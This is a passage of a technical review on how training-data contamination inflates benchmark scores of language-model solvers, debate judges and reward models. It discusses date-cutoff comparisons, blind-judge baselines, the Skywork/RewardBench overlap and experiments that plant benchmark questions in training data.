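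The team tested eight solvers from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. Accuracy rose after the cutoff in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, and by an average of 2.19 points over all 16 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the 16 results as independent, although all eight models answered the same questions. If the later papers yielded easier questions, every model's accuracy would have risen at once. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of papers may contain more trivial results.

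They then made questions from the same papers with less rewriting, by blanking out five key terms in each abstract. They also compared original and rewritten versions of multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. The changes in accuracy after the cutoff were:

| Source and solver | Text close to the original | Questions that o4-mini wrote or rewrote |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, o4-mini | −0.70 points | +1.6 (mathematics), +3.7 (physics) |
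| Papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.30 | +1.5 (mathematics), +5.1 (physics) |
| Papers, Llama 4 Scout | −1.50 | +4.1 (mathematics), +2.5 (physics) |
| Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 | −0.62 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-4 | −1.04 | +2.81 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini | −7.59 | −4.99 |

The three drops on the abstracts are small, and with only 400 papers, or about 2,000 blanks, chance alone could produce a gap of 2 points. Three older models showed larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on abstracts from an earlier collection. The coding result was similar. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after the cutoff when o4-mini changed the names, setting and test values of 400 LiveCodeBench problems but kept the solution method.

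One test of why rewriting matters used OLMo 2, a model with public training data. For 40 papers known to be in those data, the test estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of the generated ones. The model apparently relies much less on memory of the particular paper when it answers generated questions. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the sample is small and the method estimates influence without retraining the model.

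Flat accuracy across the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the source material. In *Test of Time*, the generated questions were new even when the papers were old, so the solvers may have been trained on a paper without having seen the question. Easier questions in later months could also hide some inflation. If the later questions were 5 points easier, a rise of 2.19 points would imply that the earlier scores were inflated by 2.81 points.

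A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a model can't know about events after its cutoff and so should do worse on later news even if no earlier question leaked. Zhang, Dev and colleagues recommend checking the results of date comparisons against other methods, and they warn that a model may be contaminated even if its accuracy doesn't drop.

### Applying the comparisons to a judge

In a solver's benchmark, only the question can be replaced. A judge also reads candidate answers and may read other models' arguments, and each of these can be old or new. Keeping an old question but replacing its candidate answers tests whether the judge had learned the old pair of responses, but the judge may still remember the correct answer to the question. Replacing both the question and the candidate answers prevents either kind of memory from helping.

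New answers may also differ in quality, which changes how hard the pairs are to judge. Suppose a solver remembers the jaw question and writes a flawless argument for the left lateral pterygoid, but makes small mistakes in its correct answer to a new anatomy question. A judge that has seen neither question would find the old pair easier. If it picked the right response in 75% of such old pairs and 68% of the new ones, its accuracy would drop by 7 points even though its old score wasn't inflated. *RewardBench 2* changed the questions and the responses together. Malik and colleagues collected the new responses from 20 models and some human writers.

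*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tests separately how changing the solvers and changing the questions affect judges fine-tuned on examples of judging. Answers from solvers newer than those in the training data were challenging for most judges, while answers from older solvers were relatively easy. All the judges lost some accuracy on questions that were not in their training data. This is direct evidence that a judge's accuracy can differ between seen and unseen questions, but the seen questions came from the judge's specialised training, where exposure is probably much stronger than from a stray web page in pretraining.

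To hold answer quality fixed in an experiment on debate, people could write a matching new question for each old two-choice question, with the same subject, the same number of reasoning steps and an equally tempting wrong answer. For the jaw question, "Which muscle pulls the lower jaw backward?" with the lateral pterygoid as the wrong answer would be too easy, because that muscle pulls the jaw forward. Experts who don't know which questions are new would then rate the wrong answers, and the team would drop pairs that don't match.

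The same two models debate both sets, with the same instructions and number of rounds. Each debater gets the reference solution to every question, so that it doesn't need to remember the old solutions to argue well. The experts also rate a sample of the arguments to check whether memory still makes the debaters more fluent on the old questions.

The judge then answers both sets twice, once directly and once after a debate. A control judge that has seen neither set does the same, which measures any difference in difficulty that the matching missed. The following made-up scores continue the earlier example of a judge that has seen 30% of the old questions:

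| Judge and protocol | Old questions | New questions | Drop | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed judge, direct answering | 70.5% | 58.0% | 12.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Exposed judge, debate | 77.5% | 68.0% | 9.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Control judge, direct answering | 56.0% | 54.0% | 2.0 points | |
| Control judge, debate | 64.0% | 62.0% | 2.0 points | |

The control judge loses 2 points under both protocols, so the new questions are slightly harder. Subtracting those 2 points from the exposed judge's drops leaves 10.5 points of inflation for direct answering and 7.5 for debate, as in the earlier example. Because direct answering was inflated more, accuracy on the old questions understated debate's benefit by 3 points.

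The subtraction assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both judges' accuracy by the same number of points. This assumption could fail if the control judge is much weaker, as it may have with the older models on the TruthfulQA twin. The design also needs many questions. With 500 in each set and the four scores treated as independent, each inflation estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the estimate for direct answering would be barely distinguishable from zero and the one for debate would not be. With 2,000 in each set, the margin falls to about 4 points. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in total, which is too few for this design.

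*reWordBench* tests judges on altered versions of old items, and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* varies questions and answers separately. Each covers part of the design, using judges that assess written responses. Neither compares direct answering with debate, so their results don't show whether old questions inflate accuracy by different amounts under the two protocols.

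## Testing the judge without the source text or the arguments

Writing matched new questions takes a lot of work, but debate experiments usually already include an easier test, the direct-answering baseline, which in some tasks also shows whether the judge remembers the material. Unlike most of the evidence so far, the results below come from judges.

### Questions about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges about stories that only the debaters could read. One question was "What is Paul doing in Tangier?" A judge that doesn't know the story can only guess whether he is on a business trip to find a source of protein, which is the correct answer, or scouting locations for thrill-seeking tourists.

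As in the earlier upper bound for two-choice questions, if a judge with accuracy $A$ either knows each answer or guesses, it knows a share $k = 2A - 1$ of the answers. A judge that scores 60% would know 20% of them, and one that scores 50% would know none. A score near 50% is therefore good evidence that the judge has no usable memory of the stories, though the stories may still have been in its training data.

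The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with long texts. Khan and colleagues used only its science-fiction stories, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens. They kept questions that every annotator answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half answered correctly after skimming the story for 45 seconds. The debaters could quote the story, and a program told the judge which quotes were exact. These were the results:

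| What the judge saw besides the question and two answers | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant's arguments | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | Not tested |

Khan and colleagues say the first row helps identify contamination in the judge's training. They chose science fiction stories from the 1950s to 1970s because few human judges would have read them. This precaution doesn't work for models because the stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that developers have often used for training, so the models may well have trained on them.

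The baseline also affects how large the benefit of debate appears. Khan and colleagues measure how much of the gap between a judge without the story and a judge with it the debate closes:

$$\frac{A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{alone}}}{A_{\text{story}} - A_{\text{alone}}} = \frac{75.6 - 48}{92.5 - 48} \approx 62\%$$

If memory had raised the judge's unaided score to 60% and the other two scores had stayed the same, this figure would have been only 48%.

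### How much a chance score rules out

The models' 48% comes from 47 questions, so its margin of error is about 14 points. The judge's accuracy over many such questions could be as high as 62%, which would mean it knew 24% of the answers. Khan and colleagues also compared the protocols on 400 questions, where a chance score would have a margin of about 5 points. Debate again clearly beat the baseline.

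Guessing may also have an accuracy above or below 50%. The human judges, who had probably never read the stories, scored 60% on a separate set of 24 questions, so some questions or answers apparently contain clues. Accuracy could also be below 50%, because Khan and colleagues paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that annotators found most tempting. For example, tourism sounds like a more natural reason to visit Tangier than protein. If a judge's guesses were right only 40% of the time, a score of 48% would be inflated by 8 points. The human result makes accuracy below 50% less likely, though people and models may find different answers tempting.

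A judge's preference for one answer position can also hide what it remembers. Khan and colleagues showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%, whatever it remembered. All the model judges preferred one position to some degree, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest preference.

Even a precisely measured chance score is evidence only about what the judge can recall from the question and the two answers. In a debate, the judge also reads exact quotes from the story, which might trigger recall of a passage when the question did not. Memory could then inflate the debate score but not the baseline. Judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. Recognising the text could produce this result, although the more obvious explanation is that the quotes contain the evidence while the arguments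 help the wrong side.

### A judge that scored 67% without the text

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, reports a much higher baseline on QuALITY. The judges and debaters were all versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and training rewarded it for persuading the judge. Meanwhile the judge learned to predict the correct answer from the arguments. A "blind judge" had the same training but saw only the questions and answers. Their accuracy on 500 questions held out from this training was:

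| Training steps | Judge that read the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge's 67% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is well above chance. If memory explained all of the excess, the judge would have known 34% of the answers. After 50 steps, the arguments raised accuracy by 10.7 points overall, which would then mean a gain of about 16 points on the questions the judge didn't know.

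But memory is only one explanation. Khan and colleagues used only science fiction so that real-world knowledge would not help the judge. Radhakrishnan drew questions at random from QuALITY, which also includes magazine articles, and a model could answer some questions about those from general knowledge. For some questions, the wording of the answers may also have revealed which one was correct. Training didn't improve the blind judge's accuracy on the held-out questions, so it apparently learned no new shortcuts that work across questions, but it may have known some from the start. Radhakrishnan doesn't discuss in the main text of the update whether Claude 2 had been trained on the passages.

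### When the judge has all the information

A high score without help is even harder to interpret when the answer doesn't depend on a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks, which differ in what the judge lacks when it answers directly:

| Task | Hidden from the judge | How a judge could answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | A story | Memory of the story or question, or clues in the wording |
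| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | A Wikipedia article | General knowledge or memory |
| GPQA with explanations | An expert's explanation | Scientific skill or memory |
| MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K, PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA and MMMU | Nothing | Knowledge, reasoning or memory |

On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Every judge did best when it read the text itself. But a high direct score would be strong evidence of memory on only one of the nine tasks, QuALITY, and even there, clues in the wording could raise the score. Kenton and colleagues note that models probably know much more about BoolQ's facts than about QuALITY's stories. They describe no contamination check, which fits the team member's remark on LessWrong that probably nobody had checked in depth.

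Khan and colleagues had also tried debate on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, with GPT-4 as both judge and debaters. On ten public benchmarks, including MMLU, debate did worse than the best non-debate method on all but TruthfulQA. They point out that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can rely on its own expertise and ignore the debate. A judge that remembered the answers would also be able to ignore it.

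Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used harder tasks. CodeContests+ consists of programming-contest problems from an older dataset, with new test cases. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers also measured how often each judge could solve the tasks by itself:

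| Task | Judge | Solved alone | Change in judging score, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| CodeContests+ | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| CodeContests+ | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 |

The judging score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B were not statistically significant.

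Elasky and colleagues treat the solve rates as a measure of difficulty, and they chose the datasets for their difficulty and reliable labels. But memorization could also explain some of the coding results. Suppose Qwen3.5-35B had seen 30% of the problems and solved 95% of those. By the mixture formula, it would then have solved only 52.4% of the unseen problems, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3-4B's rate if that model had seen none of them. Exposure on this scale is plausible, since Spiesberger and colleagues found close matches for many programming-contest problems in Olmo 3's training data. The solve rates alone can't distinguish memorization from a real difference in skill.

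### High accuracy on new statements

Judges can also score well on questions that are almost certainly new to them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Judges picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Before the debate, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85.3%. The models had probably never seen these pairs as test questions, but they could have learned the facts elsewhere, so high accuracy without the arguments is not by itself evidence of contamination.

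After the debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79.0%. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People gained more points than GPT-5.2 partly because they had more room to improve. The net gain was 28% of the initial errors for the human judges and 37% for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 result is weak evidence because its p-value was 0.044 and the team ran more than 40 experiments on models, so chance alone could easily produce one such result. The human judges' initial accuracy isn't a measure of what people typically know, because the design ensured that about half of them began with a false belief about the topic.

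Carro and colleagues describe the direct-answering baseline in earlier studies as a control for contamination, and they measure each judge's initial belief for the same purpose. Both methods keep researchers from crediting the debate with answers the judge already knew, but neither corrects the measured gain, which can shrink when the judge has seen the questions.

### Recognising an answer the judge could not produce

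A judge that can solve few of the benchmark questions itself may still benefit from having seen them. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so it can't have reproduced more than that share of the answers from memory. As a judge, however, it only had to decide whether another model's grid was correct, and it might recognise a correct grid that it could not have produced.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a judge would get 60% of its verdicts right if it had no memory of the puzzles. If it can reproduce the answers to 12.5% of the puzzles, and always judges those correctly, its accuracy rises to 65%. If it also recognises the answers to another 30% when it sees them, and judges those correctly too, its accuracy rises to 77%. Its direct score would be 12.5% in both cases if it solved none of the other puzzles.

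Earlier experiments suggest that seeing an answer helps judges a lot. In a LessWrong post, Elasky and Nakasako compared seven formats on BigCodeBench+, a set of coding tasks, and on ARC-AGI puzzles. In nearly every condition, the judge was at least as accurate when it saw only the proposed solutions and none of the arguments. They conclude that any improvement over direct answering came entirely from seeing the answers.

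The judges could have done well without recognising the answers. Checking a program is often easier than writing one. A judge could also do well by trusting the stronger model, because both proposed solutions were correct in 82% of the GPT-5 rounds on the coding tasks. The post doesn't address contamination, and recognition would be hard to distinguish from these explanations without changing the questions.

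The results suggest a better baseline for measuring the effect of arguments: show the judge the question and the proposed answer, but no arguments. Elasky and colleagues include this condition in their later study. Memory can inflate this baseline too, which would affect their main conclusion. They found that debate helped only when the critic classified solutions better than the judge did on this baseline and the judge checked the critic's claims. If the judge had seen the problems and the critic had not, the judge's score would rise and the gap between them would shrink. The researchers might then predict that debate won't help this judge, even though it would help on new problems.

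The post also gives a reason to doubt that memory helps the judge equally in every protocol. In one set of coding experiments, adding two consultants' arguments to the bare solutions changed 4.6% of the judge's verdicts, while adding a debate changed 21%. About three quarters of the changes after a debate made the judge less accurate. The experiments don't show whether any of the changed verdicts came from memory, but a judge that changes its verdicts this often could easily discard a remembered answer.

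### Controls that researchers could add

Researchers could test whether a story's text triggers recall by showing the judge a scrambled passage. For the Tangier question, they would shuffle the words of the conversation in which Paul and the narrator compare jobs. The judge would still see "protein", "tourists" and "scouting", but not who said what. Shuffled words can still contain clues, so the researchers would repeat the test with newly written stories. If the scrambled text raised accuracy from 50% to 60% on the old stories but only from 50% to 53% on the new ones, the extra 7 points would suggest that the old text had triggered recall.

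Another control is to hide the question and show only the answer choices, as Deußer and colleagues did with Jev. If Radhakrishnan's blind judge still scored 67%, the choices alone would explain its score, either because their wording reveals the correct one or because the judge has memorised them. If it fell to 50%, the score must have depended on the question, and either knowledge or memory could explain it, as with Jev. The same control could help with reward models. A reward model that ranks two responses correctly without the question must be relying on their style, on obvious errors in them, or on memory of the labelled pair. Testing it on new responses from the same solvers would help to distinguish these explanations.

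Researchers could also run the baseline on an older model whose training ended before the benchmark appeared. On MMLU, a lower score from the older model would be weak evidence that the newer judge had seen the questions, because older models also have less knowledge and weaker reasoning. The comparison is fairer on QuALITY, where skill is little help without the story. If the newer judge scored 67% and the older model 50%, exposure to the questions would be a plausible explanation, though the newer judge might also be better at spotting clues. If both scored 67%, exposure to the questions would not be needed to explain the newer judge's score, but both models might have memorized the stories, which were online before anyone wrote questions about them.

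## Adding or removing the questions in training

Most methods of estimating inflation compare different questions or different models, so differences in difficulty or skill get into the estimate. Changing the training data avoids this. A researcher trains two copies of one model, gives the benchmark questions to only one of them, and tests both on the same benchmark. The gap between their scores is

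$$A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} = I + d + \varepsilon$$

where $I$ is the inflation from the added questions, $d$ is the effect of anything else that differed between the copies, and $\varepsilon$ is chance.

To keep $d$ near zero, both copies need the same starting model, training settings, stopping rule and test prompt. They also need the same amount of training data, so other examples should replace the missing questions. For a judge, these should be about as well labelled as the ones they replace. Suppose a team removes 5,000 labelled pairs from a reward model's training data. The retrained judge loses 2 points because it has not memorized those questions, but gains 2.5 because many of the removed labels were bad. Its score rises half a point, and the team wrongly concludes that training on the questions had not raised it.

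The comparison also measures only the effect of the exposure that the researcher adds or removes. If the starting model memorized the answer to the jaw question in pretraining, both copies have it memorized, and the gap in their accuracy doesn't include that part of the inflation.

### The Skywork reward models

The clearest test on judges was unplanned. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained two reward models, one built from Llama 3.1 8B and the other from Gemma 2 27B, on about 80,000 pairs of responses from public datasets. In October 2024, the Llama model ranked seventh on the RewardBench leaderboard and the Gemma model ranked first. While Liu and colleagues were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

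In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Lambert traced the overlap to Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset made by giving Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template, so that the model wrote both the user's message and the reply. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the prompts that later turned up in RewardBench, though he says the origin of each one needs more study. One match is a long request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality, which two sources are unlikely to have invented separately. Other matches may be more innocent, since some RewardBench prompts come from Alpaca, a popular training set.

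Lambert's script flags a training prompt if it shares a run of at least seven words with any RewardBench prompt. (Liu and colleagues describe the rule as more than seven.) They ran it on their own data and on two other widely used datasets:

| Training dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
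| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, after removal | 445 | 460 |

They then removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 or so. The scores went up:

| RewardBench section | 8B, original | 8B, retrained | 27B, original | 27B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
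| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

At face value, the matched prompts lowered accuracy by about half a point. Real contamination should have raised the original scores, so Liu and colleagues put the word "contamination" in quotation marks.

### Why removing the matches didn't lower the scores

The script compared only the prompts. For each prompt in the Magpie data, Llama had written five responses, which another reward model, ArmoRM, scored. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the training pair. The Skywork models were therefore probably trained on some of RewardBench's questions, but with different responses and a label from a different source. For the jaw question, both responses in the pair might have named the correct muscle, and ArmoRM might have scored the clearer one higher. A reward model trained on this pair would learn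 little about whether a response that chooses I is better than one that chooses E.

Lambert's breakdown of the matches makes large inflation less likely. Of the 673 RewardBench prompts with a match, 530 are in the reasoning section, including 233 of its 447 mathematics items. If seeing the prompts had helped much, both reasoning scores should have dropped after the removal, but they rose.

However, removing 92% of the matching training prompts only reduced the number of RewardBench prompts with a match from 673 to 460. The 213 prompts that no longer had a match make up 7% of the benchmark, so even a 5-point loss of accuracy on them would have lowered the overall score by only about a third of a point.

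Liu and colleagues also retrained the models after removing every pair with a matched prompt, and they describe the results as virtually identical. The remaining matches are therefore unlikely to have raised the scores, although they don't give the new figures. The removal could have missed paraphrased prompts. The 8B model may also have been trained on the prompts before Liu and colleagues used it. It comes from the same family as the Llama model that apparently reproduced them, and Meta may have trained both on the same text.

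Liu and colleagues hypothesize that removing the matched pairs raised the scores because many of those pairs expressed preferences that conflict with the ones RewardBench measures. They read the matched and unmatched prompts and found no obvious difference, and they left a study of the responses to future work. The hypothesis is plausible because the scores are sensitive to the choice of pairs. When they filtered the data further for quality, down to 66,000 pairs, the two models reached 94.9 and 96.3, a gain four to five times as large as the one from removing the matches. They say it is unclear whether these high scores reflect overfitting or a better reward model. They could have tested the hypothesis by removing about 5,000 unmatched Magpie Ultra pairs at random, since a similar rise in the scores would have meant that the overlap was irrelevant.

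The retraining also added early stopping, which often prevents overfitting. The team set aside a small part of the Magpie data and used the model's performance on it to decide when to stop training. The original models had trained for two passes through the data. If early stopping raised the 8B model's score by 1.5 points, then removing the matched pairs lowered it by about 0.9 points, which would mean those pairs had inflated the original score. Retraining on the original data with early stopping would have shown whether they had.

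Finally, the differences may be noise. On 2,985 prompts, a score near 93% has a margin of error of about 1 point. Comparing two models on the same prompts is somewhat more precise, but Liu and colleagues report only one score per version, so readers can't tell how much scores vary between training runs. The 27B model dropped by 1.5 points on hard chat while the 8B model rose by 1.1, which suggests that changes of this size are common.

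The most likely explanation is that the models saw matching prompts but not RewardBench's responses or labels, and that better labels, early stopping or chance produced the small rise. The results are hard to reconcile with inflation of several points from these prompts, but they don't rule out inflation of half a point. The experiment provides no evidence about judges trained on the benchmark's own labelled pairs.

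The number of matches also predicted the scores poorly. Preference 700K has nearly three times as many matching training prompts as the original Skywork data, but Liu and colleagues trained the same two starting models on it and they scored only 86.9 and 88.1. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Wang's criticism of reward-model evaluation

Liu and colleagues could run their test because the training data were public. In July 2025 the Skywork team released a second generation of reward models without the data. The best of them, an 8B model trained on 40 million pairs, beat earlier models on most of the benchmarks its developers reported. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, found these results hard to believe, especially the one on JudgeBench. The developers reported that the model scored slightly below o3-mini-high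 on that benchmark, but Wang measured it at 82%, slightly above the 80.9% listed for o3-mini-high on the leaderboard. A reward model of this kind does about as much computation as it takes to write one word, while o3-mini-high writes thousands of words of reasoning before it answers.

Wang had no access to the data, so he tested the model for dependence on a quirk of JudgeBench. Its knowledge questions tell the solver to repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "IIIII" for the jaw question. He removed the instruction and the repeated letters. The responses still contained the chosen letter once, so he expected a sound judge to do equally well:

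| Skywork 8B reward model | Original pairs | Repeated letters removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation, 40 million pairs (Llama) | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 points |
| Second generation (Llama) | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Second generation (Qwen3) | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First generation, original data (Llama) | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First generation, matches removed (Llama) | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

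The first two rows come close to an experiment with added data. According to Wang, the first model had about 14 million more training pairs than the second. It scored 5.8 points higher on the original items but 3.2 points lower when the repeated letters were removed. The extra data apparently helped only when the items kept JudgeBench's repeated-letter format.

Wang calls this overfitting to JudgeBench's template and says the model may have trained on benchmark data. Wang is right to be cautious, because there are only 154 pairs, so the 13.6-point drop is 21 pairs and the 4.6-point drop is 7. The repeated letters also make the final answer easy to find. A judge could have learned to look for a clear final answer from any multiple-choice data, and would then do worse without one even if it had never seen JudgeBench. The test also can't show whether the model has seen MMLU-Pro, the source of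 the questions, because MMLU-Pro has no instruction to repeat the letter.

Wang's broader complaint is that warning flags, like the one Lambert added to RewardBench's leaderboard for models trained on the Skywork data, give developers a reason to hide their data. Nearly all the reward-model benchmarks publish their prompts and both responses, so a developer can train on them, or on paraphrases that a search for matching words would miss. A developer who does this is likely to get caught if they release their training data, but not if they release only the finished model. Wang compares the situation to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which honest sellers leave because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

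He suggests that leaderboards label each model by how much its developers have released. The labels would leave the scores as they are and only tell readers which ones they can check. He also suggests keeping some benchmarks' data private, or using each reward model to train the same solver and measuring how good the solver becomes, though he expects this last option to be expensive.

### Planting questions in solvers

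Researchers have more control in experiments on solvers because they can add the questions to the training data themselves. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) fine-tuned ten solvers on each of five benchmarks, using one pass through the data to imitate accidental exposure and three passes on benchmark data alone to imitate cheating. Accuracy rose in the vast majority of cases. The researchers also checked that the training had not damaged the solvers, which still correctly answered more than 90% of the questions they had got right before and predicted unrelated text about as well.

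In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained separate small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 problems, and the solver has to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. Models trained on up to ten copies did about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to nearly the maximum.

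Almost all of that accuracy came from memory. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the models got at most 0.04% right, however many copies of the problems they had trained on. Models this small can't do competition mathematics, so their accuracy on the original problems is almost entirely inflation from training on them. A larger model could solve many of the problems without having seen them, so training on them would raise its accuracy less.

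Loss on the test set fell after far fewer copies than it took to change accuracy. A single copy pushed almost every model's loss below the level that the researchers extrapolated it could reach with unlimited training on the clean text. A recall probe based on loss could therefore correctly flag a model with one to ten copies in its training data even though its accuracy had hardly changed, so it would be a mistake to infer inflated accuracy from that result.

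These doses are very large. One hundred copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest one's. But a judge may need fewer copies to benefit. A solver on MATH has to reproduce a solution of up to nearly 2,000 tokens, while a judge given two responses only has to choose one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that memory helped less on problems with longer solutions. In *Hubble*, where solvers faced easier formats, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. The two studies used different models, so the format may not fully explain the difference.

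### When unseen questions gain as much as seen ones

Spiesberger and colleagues, who had searched Olmo 3's training data, also fine-tuned the model on half of each of three benchmarks and tested it on both halves. They used either exact copies of the questions or semantic duplicates made for the purpose. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for the main runs. For the semantic duplicates of MuSR and ZebraLogic, the table gives the range over several ways of making them:

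| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | | 66.0% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | | 36.9% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | | 46.4% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
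| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves of the questions. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the version without fine-tuning shows that the real effect is over 21 points, whereas comparing the fine-tuned model's accuracy on seen and unseen questions gives an estimate of only 0.6 points. This is the best argument for changing the training data instead of comparing questions, because accuracy on new questions in the same style would have risen too.

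It is debatable how much of the MuSR gain counts as contamination. The fine-tuned model had practised one kind of puzzle using solutions from a stronger model, and practice on entirely new puzzles might have helped as much. The gain didn't extend to TrueDetective, another benchmark of detective puzzles, where accuracy stayed near 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, an improvement within one benchmark that doesn't carry over to related tests.

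The results were different on the other benchmarks. Training on exact copies of MBPP's exercises raised accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and only 2 on the unseen half, which looks much more like memory of particular questions. On ZebraLogic, the model's earlier training data already included exact copies of at least half of the test set, so its score without fine-tuning was not a clean baseline.

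A second experiment used a more realistic dose and a better comparison. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned copies of three base models on 10,000 examples each. For one copy of each model, they replaced 500 clean examples with semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, four per question. The rate, 4 in 10,000, matches what they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. The gains over the clean copies were:

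| Base model | Seen half | Unseen half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The contaminated and clean copies had the same amount of training, so extra training can't explain the gaps in accuracy. A third copy of Olmo, trained with exact duplicates, scored 51.2% on the unseen half, against 51.0% for the clean copy. For the two Qwen models, exact duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen half roughly as much as semantic duplicates did. The contamination rate is realistic for an easy programming benchmark but may be far too high for MuSR, since a search of Olmo 3's training data found no duplicates of it.

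A reward model trained on labelled pairs in JudgeBench's style might show the same pattern and improve on pairs it had never seen. Holding back half of the benchmark would not reveal this effect. Wang's result with the repeated letters would fit this, but nobody has tested the idea by adding such pairs to a model's training data.

### Detection after further training

Contamination can still inflate a model's score after it has become harder to detect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two solvers on data that included half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions from a stronger model. This raised average accuracy by 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with clean fine-tuning.

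They then gave the Qwen models a further stage of reinforcement learning on clean questions. The detection figures show how often a method ranked a seen question as more suspicious than an unseen one (50% for guessing):

| Qwen2.5-7B | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, contaminated copy | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy, clean copy | 38.4% | 40.5% |
| Inflation | 8.8 points | 5.0 points |
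| Detection by comparison with a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Detection by loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |

Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model after the extra training with the clean model before it. Comparing the two after the same training gives 5.0 points for Qwen and 6.3 for Llama. Some of the inflation had disappeared, at least for Qwen, but the loss test's advantage over guessing had fallen by more than half. With more of the same training, loss-based tests did about as well as guessing.

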